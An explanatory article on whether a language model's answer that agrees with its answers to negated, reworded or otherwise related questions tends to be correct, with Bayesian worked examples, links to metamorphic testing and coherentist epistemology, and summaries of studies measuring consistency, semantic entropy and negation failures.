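# Does an AI answer that agrees with the model's answers to related questions tend to be correct?

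## What a consistency check on a single answer is

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and it answers questions by predicting one word after another. Its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Researchers can grade a model on exam questions because they have the answer key, but most questions people ask a model have no key, so someone who doubts a particular answer needs another way to test it. One easy way is to ask the same model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent.

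Take the question "Is 91 a prime number?" Its negation is "Is 91 a composite number?", since every whole number above 1 is one or the other. A rewording is "Are 1 and 91 the only whole numbers that divide 91?" And a yes to the original settles a further question, "Does 7 divide 91?", because no prime above 7 is a multiple of 7. A model might give any of these sets of replies:

| Question | Set A | Set B | Set C |
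|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 a prime number? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is 91 a composite number? | Yes | No | No |
| Are 1 and 91 its only divisors? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does 7 divide 91? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result of the check | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The number 91 is 7 × 13, so every reply in set A is correct. Set B contains a contradiction, because a prime number above 7 cannot be a multiple of 7. The replies in set C are consistent with one another, but all of them are wrong.

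A second question is *related* to the original when the original's correct answer limits what the second's correct answer can be. The limit is tight for "prime" and "composite", which always take opposite answers. It is looser for the question about 7. A yes to "Is 91 prime?" would mean that 7 does not divide 91, but a no would leave that open, since some composite numbers, such as 25, are not divisible by 7. A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, and it needs no answer key. An answer *passes* when it fits the related answers and *fails* when it contradicts at least one of them. Set C contains a *consistent error*, a wrong answer that the model repeats or supports across all the checks. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) illustrates such an error with a model that names Marrakesh, rather than Rabat, as the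 capital of Morocco in both English and German.

Related questions can have answers other than yes or no. A *round trip* converts an input to another form and back, such as an English sentence into French and back into English, and compares the result with the original. When an answer took several steps, each intermediate answer it depends on can also be turned into a separate question.

### Three claims about consistency

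Three different claims go by much the same words:

- A model is consistent. This describes how the model behaves and leaves open whether its answers are true.
- Consistent models are more accurate on average. This compares one model with another.
- A consistent answer is more likely to be right than an inconsistent answer from the same model.

Somebody who holds one answer and no key can use only the claim about answers from the same model. It is a claim about *per-answer prediction*, which means using a signal to tell which single answers are right, as opposed to which models are better on average. Evidence that consistent models score higher does not establish it. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, with these invented results:

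| Model | Answers that pass | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of passing answers | Accuracy of failing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| B | 50 | 60% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| C | 20 | 40% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

Ranking these three models by consistency gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But a person who uses model B learns nothing from the check, because B's failing answers are right as often as its passing ones. Pooling the three models' answers hides this, since 74% of all passing answers are right against 51% of failing ones. That whole gap arises because the more accurate models pass more often. Useful evidence therefore compares answers from the same model.

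More consistent models are not always more accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports how small models answered clinical questions under several prompt styles. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency scores (0.845 to 0.888) and the lowest accuracy (33.0% to 43.5%), while Llama 3.2 was less consistent and more often right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce an output and then judge whether it met the stated requirement. Models whose judgments agreed with their own outputs more often also reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Within each model, however, the link between consistency on a medical concept and mistakes on that concept was not distinguishable from chance.

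The opposite pattern also occurs, where the claim about single answers holds and the claim about averages does not. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), models played various characters and judged how similar stories were, ten times per item for each character. Within any one model, the more consistent characters were not reliably more accurate. But answers were more often right on items that drew consistent votes, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 in the three models.

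### Signals of confidence

A consistency check is an alternative to older ways of guessing whether an answer is right. A *confidence signal* is any score of how sure a model is. One kind comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces. Another is the model's own rating, such as a number from 0 to 100, which it gives when asked. A variant, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when the prompt asks it to assess its answer.

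*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question several times with randomness on and measuring how much the answers agree. It resembles a consistency check, except that the question never changes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs with 50 samples per question and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the score.

Counting agreement is easy for multiple-choice answers and awkward for sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping the sampled answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. *Semantic entropy* then measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form it is

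H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g),

where p(g) is the share of samples in group g. Ten samples with one meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is making something up. A low value suggests only that its answer is stable, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

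### How to score a signal

Once somebody with an answer key has graded a batch of answers, each answer falls into one of four cells, according to whether it passed and whether it is right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted the cells for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions from each of four sets of finance questions and altered each one in up to ten ways, among them rewording, negation, translation and shuffling the answer options, with three variants of each kind. They scored the agreement among the replies from 0 to 1 and drew the line for high consistency at 0.8. With high consistency as a pass, their counts are:

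| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 |
| Fail | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 |

The counts come from 800 distinct questions, each of which appears in the table once for each kind of alteration in each experimental set-up.

A failed check can serve as an *error flag*, a mark that an answer may be wrong. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, here 801 of 2,378, or 34%. *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that are flagged, here 801 of 2,014, or 40%. Precision is useful only in comparison with the overall error rate, because random flags would have a precision equal to that rate. In these data 8.7% of all answers were wrong, so a flagged answer was about four times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

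A consistency check can have very low precision when the related questions are harder than the original. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five logic questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. One family starts from "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and includes "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. By those percentages, 139 families had at least one mistake, and the original answer was right in 135 of them. Flagging the original answer in each of those 139 families would have been a false alarm about 97% of the time. The model did worst on contrapositives, which turn "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P", and next worst on double negatives.

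*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one from Zhang and colleagues' table, the right answer passes and the wrong one fails in 37% of pairs, the reverse happens in 4%, and the remaining 59% are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.37 + 0.59/2, or 0.66.

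Most signals are graded scores rather than pass or fail, and AUROC has the advantage of not depending on a chosen threshold for them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, compared with 0.698 for P(True). A signal's AUROC can vary greatly between tasks, though. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a harmless sentence in front of each question and measured how much the answers changed. Averaged over 16 models, their score had an AUROC of 0.917 on arithmetic word problems and 0.597 on high-school statistics.

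AUROC measures only ranking, so a signal can score well even if its values are useless as probabilities. It also does not depend on how rare errors are, so *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) recommends a measure built on precision and recall when correct answers greatly outnumber incorrect ones, or the reverse.

Someone who has to act on the answers will care more about accuracy at a given coverage. *Abstention* means withholding an answer, or passing it to a person, when a signal is too weak. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system still answers. If a system kept only the passing answers in the finance table, its coverage would be 89.7% and its accuracy would rise from 91.3% to 94.2%.

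Stricter filters raise accuracy more but discard more answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models as agents that search documents in several steps before answering, and kept an answer only if three runs agreed. For three of the models, accuracy reached 87% to 88%, which was 6 to 14 percentage points higher than a single run, and coverage was 54% to 62%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same rule discarded about a third of the questions and raised accuracy by roughly one point. Accuracy figures from systems with different coverage are not comparable, since a system can score high by answering only the easy questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods by their error rates at the same coverage.

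### Where the idea comes from

Long before language models existed, software engineers had to test programs without a practical way to tell whether an output was correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing such programs by checking known relations between their outputs. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, and the distances from x to any stop on the route and from there to y must add up to the same total. In their worked example, running the program in reverse and on two legs of the route exposed a bug in how it updated distances.

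Chen and colleagues designed their follow-up tests assuming that the program still contained errors, even if its first output looked correct.

A failed check is also weaker evidence of an error when the questions and answers are in ordinary language. The relation between two distances is exact, but a paraphrase can change a question's meaning, and two different sentences can both be acceptable answers. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) describes a study in which his group collected 191 such relations for language tasks, put 36 of them into a testing tool and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults.

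Consistency checks are well suited to models whose answers people cannot verify. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied them to chess engines that play far better than any human.

An engineer who gets two incompatible distances from a program knows it has a bug and has little need to know which distance is wrong. A person with one answer from a language model needs to know whether that particular answer is wrong. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to single answers. Its tool, MetaQA, has the model restate its answer in other words and also negate it, then asks the model about each statement separately. Each time the model rejects a restatement or accepts a negation, the answer gains points toward being flagged as an error. The paper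 compares MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which relies on repeated sampling, using the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that stays low if either one is low. On the model Mistral-7B, MetaQA scored 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT 0.205.

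## Why passing a check should raise the odds of being right

A yes/no question and its negation are the easiest pair to analyze, because the two answers can be right or wrong in only four combinations. Suppose a model answers the original correctly with probability a and the negation correctly with probability b, and that its errors are *independent*, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the other. The pair passes if the two answers are opposites, which happens when both are right or both are wrong.

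| Original | Negation | Probability | If a = b = 0.8 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | ab | 64% | Pass |
| Right | Wrong | a(1 − b) | 16% | Fail |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − a)b | 16% | Fail |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 4% | Pass |

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Here it means keeping only the rows that match the result of the check and working out how often the original answer is right in them:

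P(right | pass) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

P(right | fail) = a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

So a pass raises the chance that the original answer is right from 0.8 to 0.94, and a fail lowers it to 0.5. The model's overall accuracy is still 80%, because 68% of its answers pass and 32% fail. If a failed check were used to flag errors, it would catch 80% of the wrong answers (recall), and 50% of the answers it flagged would be wrong (precision).

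The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The odds start at a/(1 − a), and a pass multiplies them by b/(1 − b). With both accuracies at 0.8, a pass raises the odds from 4 to 16. A fail divides them by the same number, which lowers them from 4 to 1. If the model only guesses at the negation, b is 0.5 and the check doesn't change the odds. If b is below 0.5, a pass makes the original answer less likely to be right.

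### When errors coincide

Both answers come from the same model, so a false belief that makes one wrong will often make the other wrong too. The next table keeps both accuracies at 80% and varies how often both answers are wrong.

| Both answers wrong | Pairs that pass | Accuracy after a pass | Share of wrong answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% | 80% |
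| 10% | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| 15% | 90% | 83% | 25% |
| 20% (errors always coincide) | 100% | 80% | 0% |

When both answers are wrong 15% of the time instead of 4%, a pass raises the chance of being right only from 0.8 to 0.83, and the check misses three quarters of the wrong answers. The pass rate also rises, so the model looks more consistent even though passing is weaker evidence that an answer is right. A failed check is still just as informative, because an answer that fails is right half the time in every row that has any failures.

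Asking more related questions helps a great deal if errors are independent, but it may not help at all if they coincide. With independent errors, the odds of being right after five passes are 4^6 to 1, or 4,096 to 1. Now suppose the model has a fixed misconception on about 15% of questions, which makes it get every related question wrong too, and otherwise gives each answer correctly 94% of the time. This model is also right 80% of the time, and both answers in a pair are wrong 15% of the time. An answer that passes one check is right with probability 0.83, but an answer that passes five is right with probability 0.80, because a correct answer sometimes fails one of the five checks while an answer based on a misconception always passes.

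Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use Bayes' rule to compare the odds that a model has connected knowledge of a subject with the odds that it memorized an isolated fact, given that it answers both the target question and neighboring questions correctly. Under their independence assumptions, the odds strongly favor connected knowledge. Their score requires the right answers to the neighboring questions, so it is not a consistency check. They used it to predict how well a correct answer holds up under pressure. They took facts that a reasoning version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added messages from simulated peers who favored or hinted at a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 11.3% on the facts with the best neighborhood scores and by 22.6% on those with the worst.

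### Questions with many possible answers

A check catches more errors on open questions, where two wrong answers usually conflict, than on a yes/no question and its negation, where two wrong answers are always consistent. Suppose an open question has one right answer and ten wrong ones, the related question is a rewording with the same right answer, and the model is again right 80% of the time on each. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the ten, both answers are wrong in 4% of pairs, but they match in only a tenth of those, or 0.4% of all pairs. The probability that an answer is right if it passes the check is then 0.64 / 0.644, or 0.994.

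With k equally likely wrong answers, a pass multiplies the odds of being right by k × b/(1 − b), where b is the model's chance of answering the related question correctly. The factor of k means that agreement can be useful even for a weak model. If the model is right 20% of the time on each wording and there are ten wrong answers, a pass raises its chance of being right from 20% to 38%. On a yes/no question, a pass would lower it to 6%. A pass helps as long as the model does better on the related question than random guessing among the k + 1 answers.

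Wrong answers are seldom spread evenly in practice. If one mistake accounts for 70% of the wrong answers and nine others share the rest equally, two wrong answers match half the time, as they would with only two equally likely wrong answers. An answer that passes the check then has a 0.97 probability of being right. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven the spread is when GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answers the same question many times. They compared runs in which the most common answer was wrong with simulated runs that had the same accuracy on each question but an even spread of wrong answers. The simulated runs had only 34% to 55% as much agreement as the real ones.

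There is some evidence that agreement is more informative when there are more possible answers. Ding measured the correlation between agreement among samples and correctness on GPQA, which has science questions with four options, and AIME, which has mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In all six model settings, the correlation was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of possible answers may not be the reason.

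### What a contradiction proves

The probabilities so far depend on assumptions about the model, but proving an error from a contradiction does not. Fluri and colleagues define a consistency rule as a pair of relations, P and Q, such that if the questions satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q. So if the questions satisfy P and the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is false. In their example, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a lower chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, but the contradiction isn't enough to tell which.

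A model's contradictions set a lower limit on its error rate. Suppose a model answers N pairs of questions and contradicts itself on D of them. Each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least D of the 2N answers are wrong. The error rate is therefore at least D/(2N), which is half the contradiction rate. For sets of m questions, the limit is the contradiction rate divided by m.

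For a yes/no question and its negation it is possible to be exact. A contradictory pair has one wrong answer and a passing pair has none or two, so

average error rate = ½ × contradiction rate + share of pairs with both answers wrong.

In the example with independent errors, the contradiction rate is 32%, so the lower limit on the error rate is 16%. The actual error rate is 20%, and the 4-point gap comes from the pairs where both answers are wrong. If both answers are wrong on 15% of pairs, the contradiction rate falls to 10% and the limit to 5%, but the error rate is still 20%. The limit applies only to the average error rate over the original question and its negation. A model that contradicts itself on 30% of pairs might answer every original correctly and get 30% of the negations wrong.

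Passing a check does not by itself make an answer likely to be right. If a model's answers to a yes/no question and its negation are consistent, they remain consistent when both are reversed, and one of the two versions is entirely wrong. A model that is right 20% of the time on each question passes 68% of the time, as often as a model that is right 80% of the time, so someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the two models apart. A passing answer is right with probability 0.94 for the better model and 0.06 for the worse one. The Bayesian argument therefore depends on outside evidence that the model usually does better than chance on questions of this kind. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) makes the same point about two experts who take a test. If they disagree, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree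 on everything, any score from zero to perfect remains possible.

The guarantee also has a version for probabilities. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability, so the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) presents a theorem by Predd and colleagues. Under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, an incoherent set always gets a larger penalty than the nearest coherent one, whatever turns out to be true. If a model gives a claim 0.8 and its negation 0.4, for example, the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. With squared error as the penalty, the incoherent pair gets 0.20 if the claim is true and 1.00 if it is false, while the coherent pair gets 0.18 and 0.98. The gap of 0.02 is half of (q + q′ − 1)², where q and q′ are the two stated probabilities. But a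 coherent pair can still get a much larger penalty than an incoherent one. If the claim is false, a model that gives it 0.9 and its negation 0.1 gets a penalty of 1.62, compared with 1.00 for the incoherent pair above.

### Three conditions for a useful check

The derivation shows that the answer to a related question is good evidence about the original only if the question is truly related, it is about as easy as the original, and the model's errors on the two questions are at least partly independent.

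A check can mistakenly treat two questions as opposites. For the number 1, the correct answer to both "Is it prime?" and "Is it composite?" is no, so a model that gets both right fails the check. A contradiction therefore no longer proves that either answer is wrong. Such mistakes make both a pass and a fail weaker evidence. If one in ten supposed negations really has the same answer as the original question, and the accuracies are still 0.8, the probability that the original answer is right is 0.92 instead of 0.94 after a pass, and 0.58 instead of 0.5 after a fail.

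Even when two questions are logically related, the relation may be too loose to expose many errors. For example, a model that wrongly answers that 97 is not prime and correctly answers that 7 does not divide it passes the check, because a number that is not divisible by 7 can still be composite.

A hard related question makes a weaker check because the model may get it wrong even when its original answer is right. If the model answers the original correctly 80% of the time and the related question 60% of the time, the original answer has a 0.86 probability of being right after a pass and 0.73 after a fail. If it answers the related question correctly 95% of the time, those probabilities become 0.99 and 0.17. A failed check makes the original answer more likely wrong than right only if the model is better at the related question than at the original. This is why Gu and Chen's double negatives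 and contrapositives were poor error flags. A related question that is easier than the original is a better check than one that is as hard as the original, as long as the model doesn't make the same errors on both.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and someone without an answer key cannot measure it. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 91 composite?" can lead a model to the same mistake, because 91 looks like a prime. "Does 7 divide 91?" requires a division, so the model has a better chance of answering it correctly even if it gets the other two wrong. A question that requires a different method is more independent, but it is often harder or less closely related to the original. A light rewording is closely related and equally easy, but it is likely to share the original's errors.

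### Agreement among witnesses

Philosophers have studied nearly the same problem with witnesses instead of questions. *Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, rather than by a foundation of beliefs that need no support. The usual objection is that any coherent set of beliefs may be contradicted by another that is just as coherent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of a well-composed novel, which may be more coherent than reality and is usually not true.

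The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the probabilistic version of the debate to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but a witness could tell so many false stories that liars would be very unlikely to choose the same one. This is the factor of k again. Olsson adds that agreement is more striking when the reports are more specific. If two witnesses to a robbery both name Steve, their agreement is more striking than if both say it was Steve, Martin or David, though both pairs agree completely. One measure of coherence divides the probability that both reports are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For identical reports it equals 1/P(A), where P(A) is the probability of the claim before anyone testifies, so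 less likely claims score higher.

Lewis thought agreement counted only if each witness had some credibility. In 1985, Laurence BonJour held that independence was enough. Michael Huemer and then Olsson proved that Lewis was right, given the standard definitions. If a witness's report alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness is equally likely to make that report whether the claim is true or false. If two such witnesses are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed, the chance that both make the report is also the same either way, so their agreement leaves the probability unchanged. In the yes/no case, this is the multiplier of 1 when b is 0.5.

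Not everybody accepts that this defeats coherentism. Huemer later rejected the proof's definitions of independence and worthless testimony. Roche argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that coherentists can accept that witnesses need individual credibility, because they deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche also suggests that BonJour may have meant "without credibility" in a weaker sense, in which a witness's report leaves the claim 50% likely to be true. Two such witnesses can be convincing. If there are eleven equally likely suspects, and each witness names the right one half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other ten, one report makes the named suspect 50% likely to be guilty, and a second independent report naming the same suspect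 raises that to 91%.

Even credible and independent witnesses do not make coherence a reliable guide to truth in every case. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assume sources that are independent, partly reliable and all equally reliable. They require independence because sources that act in unison are no better than a single source. Their measure of reliability, r, is 1 minus a ratio: the chance of getting a report when it is false, divided by the chance of getting it when it is true. It is 0 for a worthless source and 1 for a perfect one. They then compare two pairs of reported claims:

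| | Both true beforehand | Exactly one false | Both false | Both true after the reports, r = 0.9 | Both true after the reports, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Pair 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

Pair 2 is more likely to be true if the sources are reliable, and pair 1 is more likely if they are less reliable. Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims themselves, so one pair must be at least as coherent as the other however reliable the sources are. Whichever pair that is, it is less likely to be true at some level of reliability. For pairs, a difference in initial plausibility can explain this flip, but that explanation fails for sets of three claims. Bovens and Hartmann give two triples that each start with a 5% chance of being entirely true, and the order still flips. With r at 0.9, the first triple has a probability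 of 0.61 and the second 0.65, while with r at 0.5 the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.15. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that their weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

Olsson later proved a similar theorem in a different way. Coherence can still be useful evidence despite both results. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, which the encyclopedia also describes, more coherent sets were more likely to be true in most cases for almost all established measures. The theorems concern the chance that every claim in a set is true, which is a stricter condition than one answer being true. But they are a reason not to compare consistency scores across different sets of related questions without some idea of how reliable the model is on each set.

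## Asking the opposite: negation and complement checks

The opposite of a yes/no question is the easiest related question to write, and exactly one of the two has "yes" as its correct answer. A model that gives the same reply to both has contradicted itself, but this can be only weak evidence against its original answer. Language models often answer questions containing "not" much less accurately than the same questions without it, so in many contradictory pairs the reply to the negated question is the wrong one.

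### How to run the check

The check needs a statement that is either true or false, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" rather than just "Madrid". The opposite can be a *negation*, which adds "not", or an *exhaustive alternative*, which covers every case in which the original is false. "The token is blue" is the opposite of "The token is red" only if the token has to be one or the other. Imel and Qi (2026) ensured this in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* by stating in the prompt that a sealed box holds exactly one token, either red or blue.

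The position of the "not" matters too. "Is it not true that the token is red?" contains a negation, but people also ask it when they expect a yes. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?"

The model then gets the opposite question in a new conversation that doesn't contain its first reply. Otherwise it could make its second answer agree with the first.

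If a model answers yes or no, it passes when its answers to a question and its negation differ. If it gives probabilities, the two should add up to 1. A model that puts the probability of a claim at 0.7 and that of its negation at 0.6 misses by 0.3. The tester has to decide how large a miss counts as a failure, and part of any miss may be random. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that reports either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance and independently, for a claim and its negation. Its average reports add up to 1, but a single pair misses by 0.3 on average. Asking each question several times and averaging the replies removes failures of this kind. Averaging does not help with a model that always reports 0.5, which passes every time but gives no information about which claims are true.

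The method extends to three or more outcomes if exactly one of them must hold. Li and colleagues used 160 items with three possible labels each. In 100 items, the model classified one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. In the other 60, it decided whether passages from medical research supported a yes, a no or an uncertain answer to a question. For each label X, they asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked once which label applies, for a total of ten questions per item. The laws of probability connect the answers in several ways beyond simple negation.

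Li and colleagues put the questions to two systems. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model with downloadable weights, and they got probabilities from it in two ways. The *first-token readout* uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. For the *verbalized readout*, they asked the model to write its probabilities down. The table gives the average miss on some of the other relations for Jev and for Qwen's first-token readout.

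| Relation that should hold | Jev | Qwen, first-token |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "one of the other two" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three single labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Not X" and "one of the other two" are equal | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "X" as a yes/no question equals X as a multiple-choice option | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Jev's three single-label probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Each probability was only 0.047 too high on average, but the sum counts that excess three times. A set of outcomes can therefore reveal a small bias that a single negation pair would barely show. But because the sum was too high on nearly every item, the excess does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

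### How often models contradict themselves

Li and colleagues got 480 negation pairs from the three labels of each item. In the table, "yes" means a probability above 0.5 and "no" means a probability below 0.5.

| | Average miss | Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first-token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, verbalized | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

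Randomness explains little of this, since repeating identical requests to Jev would produce an average miss of only 0.013. When a model gives the same reply to both questions in a pair, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. Qwen's first-token readout was therefore wrong on at least 200 of its 960 answers (21%), and Jev on at least 32 (3%).

Jev's misses shrank as it became more confident. They averaged 0.142 where its probability for the original statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 where it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Jev's probability alone therefore shows roughly where the check is likely to fail. Qwen's first-token misses varied little with confidence. They were 0.296 for its least confident answers, 0.333 for the middle group and 0.272 for its most confident ones. Many of these misses seem to give little reason to doubt Qwen's first answer, although a failure unrelated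 to confidence could in principle carry new information. They look like the average for the label "entailment", where Qwen confidently rejected the label and then failed to endorse the rejection, giving 0.11 to the statement that the label is entailment and only 0.42 to the statement that it is not.

The two systems also tended to miss on different questions. Their probabilities for the labels had a correlation of 0.87, but the sizes of their misses had a correlation of only 0.18. If contradictions mainly marked hard questions, the misses should overlap more. Difficulty may explain some of Qwen's misses, which on the sentence pairs tended to be larger where 100 human annotators disagreed more (a correlation of 0.45). For Jev that correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Li and colleagues' main analyses relate the misses to confidence and human disagreement, not to whether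 each answer was right.

A model may contradict itself on a question and its opposite only because it is sensitive to wording. Imel and Qi tested this with three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, in 24 small invented worlds with exactly two outcomes each, such as a switch that is on or off. Each model played a participant in a simulated discussion who starts with a probability for a claim, sees the probabilities reported by four peers and sometimes evidence, and then reports a new probability. To ask the opposite, Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its alternative and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. They also reworded each claim without changing its meaning.

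For all three models, with and without evidence, asking the opposite moved the reports two to ten times as much as rewording did. General sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't explain these models' failures. It may explain some of Jev's failures, because Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "one of the other two", which mean the same thing, differed by 0.060, almost as much as its average miss on negation pairs.

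The check can also catch inconsistency that repeated sampling misses. Imel and Qi drew 80 replies to each question in six of the worlds. With evidence in the prompt, Qwen3-4B gave the same reply to a question all 80 times, so repeated sampling would have found perfect agreement. But in those worlds, the sum of its probabilities for a claim and its opposite was still off from 1 by about 0.3 on average.

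Larger models may be much more consistent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite fit together almost perfectly. The check would flag almost none of such a model's wrong answers.

### Why a failure may not count against the original answer

A failed check lowers confidence in the original answer only if the model handles negated questions well, and several studies have found models that do not. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They counted a completion as correct if the model preferred suitable words to unsuitable ones, such as "dog" to "frog" for the negated sentence. Llama-3.1 was right on 95.5%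 of the plain sentences and 54.6% of the negated ones.

Completing a sentence isn't the same as answering yes or no, but these two accuracies show what the formula from the previous section gives for a model that is good at plain questions and close to guessing on negated ones. With a = 0.955 and b = 0.546, and independent errors,

P(right | pass) = 0.955 × 0.546 / (0.955 × 0.546 + 0.045 × 0.454) = 0.96

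P(right | fail) = 0.955 × 0.454 / (0.955 × 0.454 + 0.045 × 0.546) = 0.95

The original answer is right about 96% of the time after a pass and 95% after a fail, so the check barely helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It would also fail 46% of all answers.

In Zhou and colleagues' test, adding "not" shifted Llama-3.1's preference toward the right answer in 98.8% of cases, but often not by enough to change its top answer. They traced part of the problem to attention modules in the network's later layers. Attention modules move information between words, and these ones promote words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling them raised accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%, measured with one right and one wrong word per sentence. The failures thus come partly from how the network handles negated sentences, rather than from missing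 knowledge of the subject.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar problem when they asked newer models open questions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Every original answer in this sample was correct, so treating a repeated answer as a sign that the original was wrong would have produced a false alarm each time. The six open models were also more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident of it, so the false alarms would be most common among confident correct answers.

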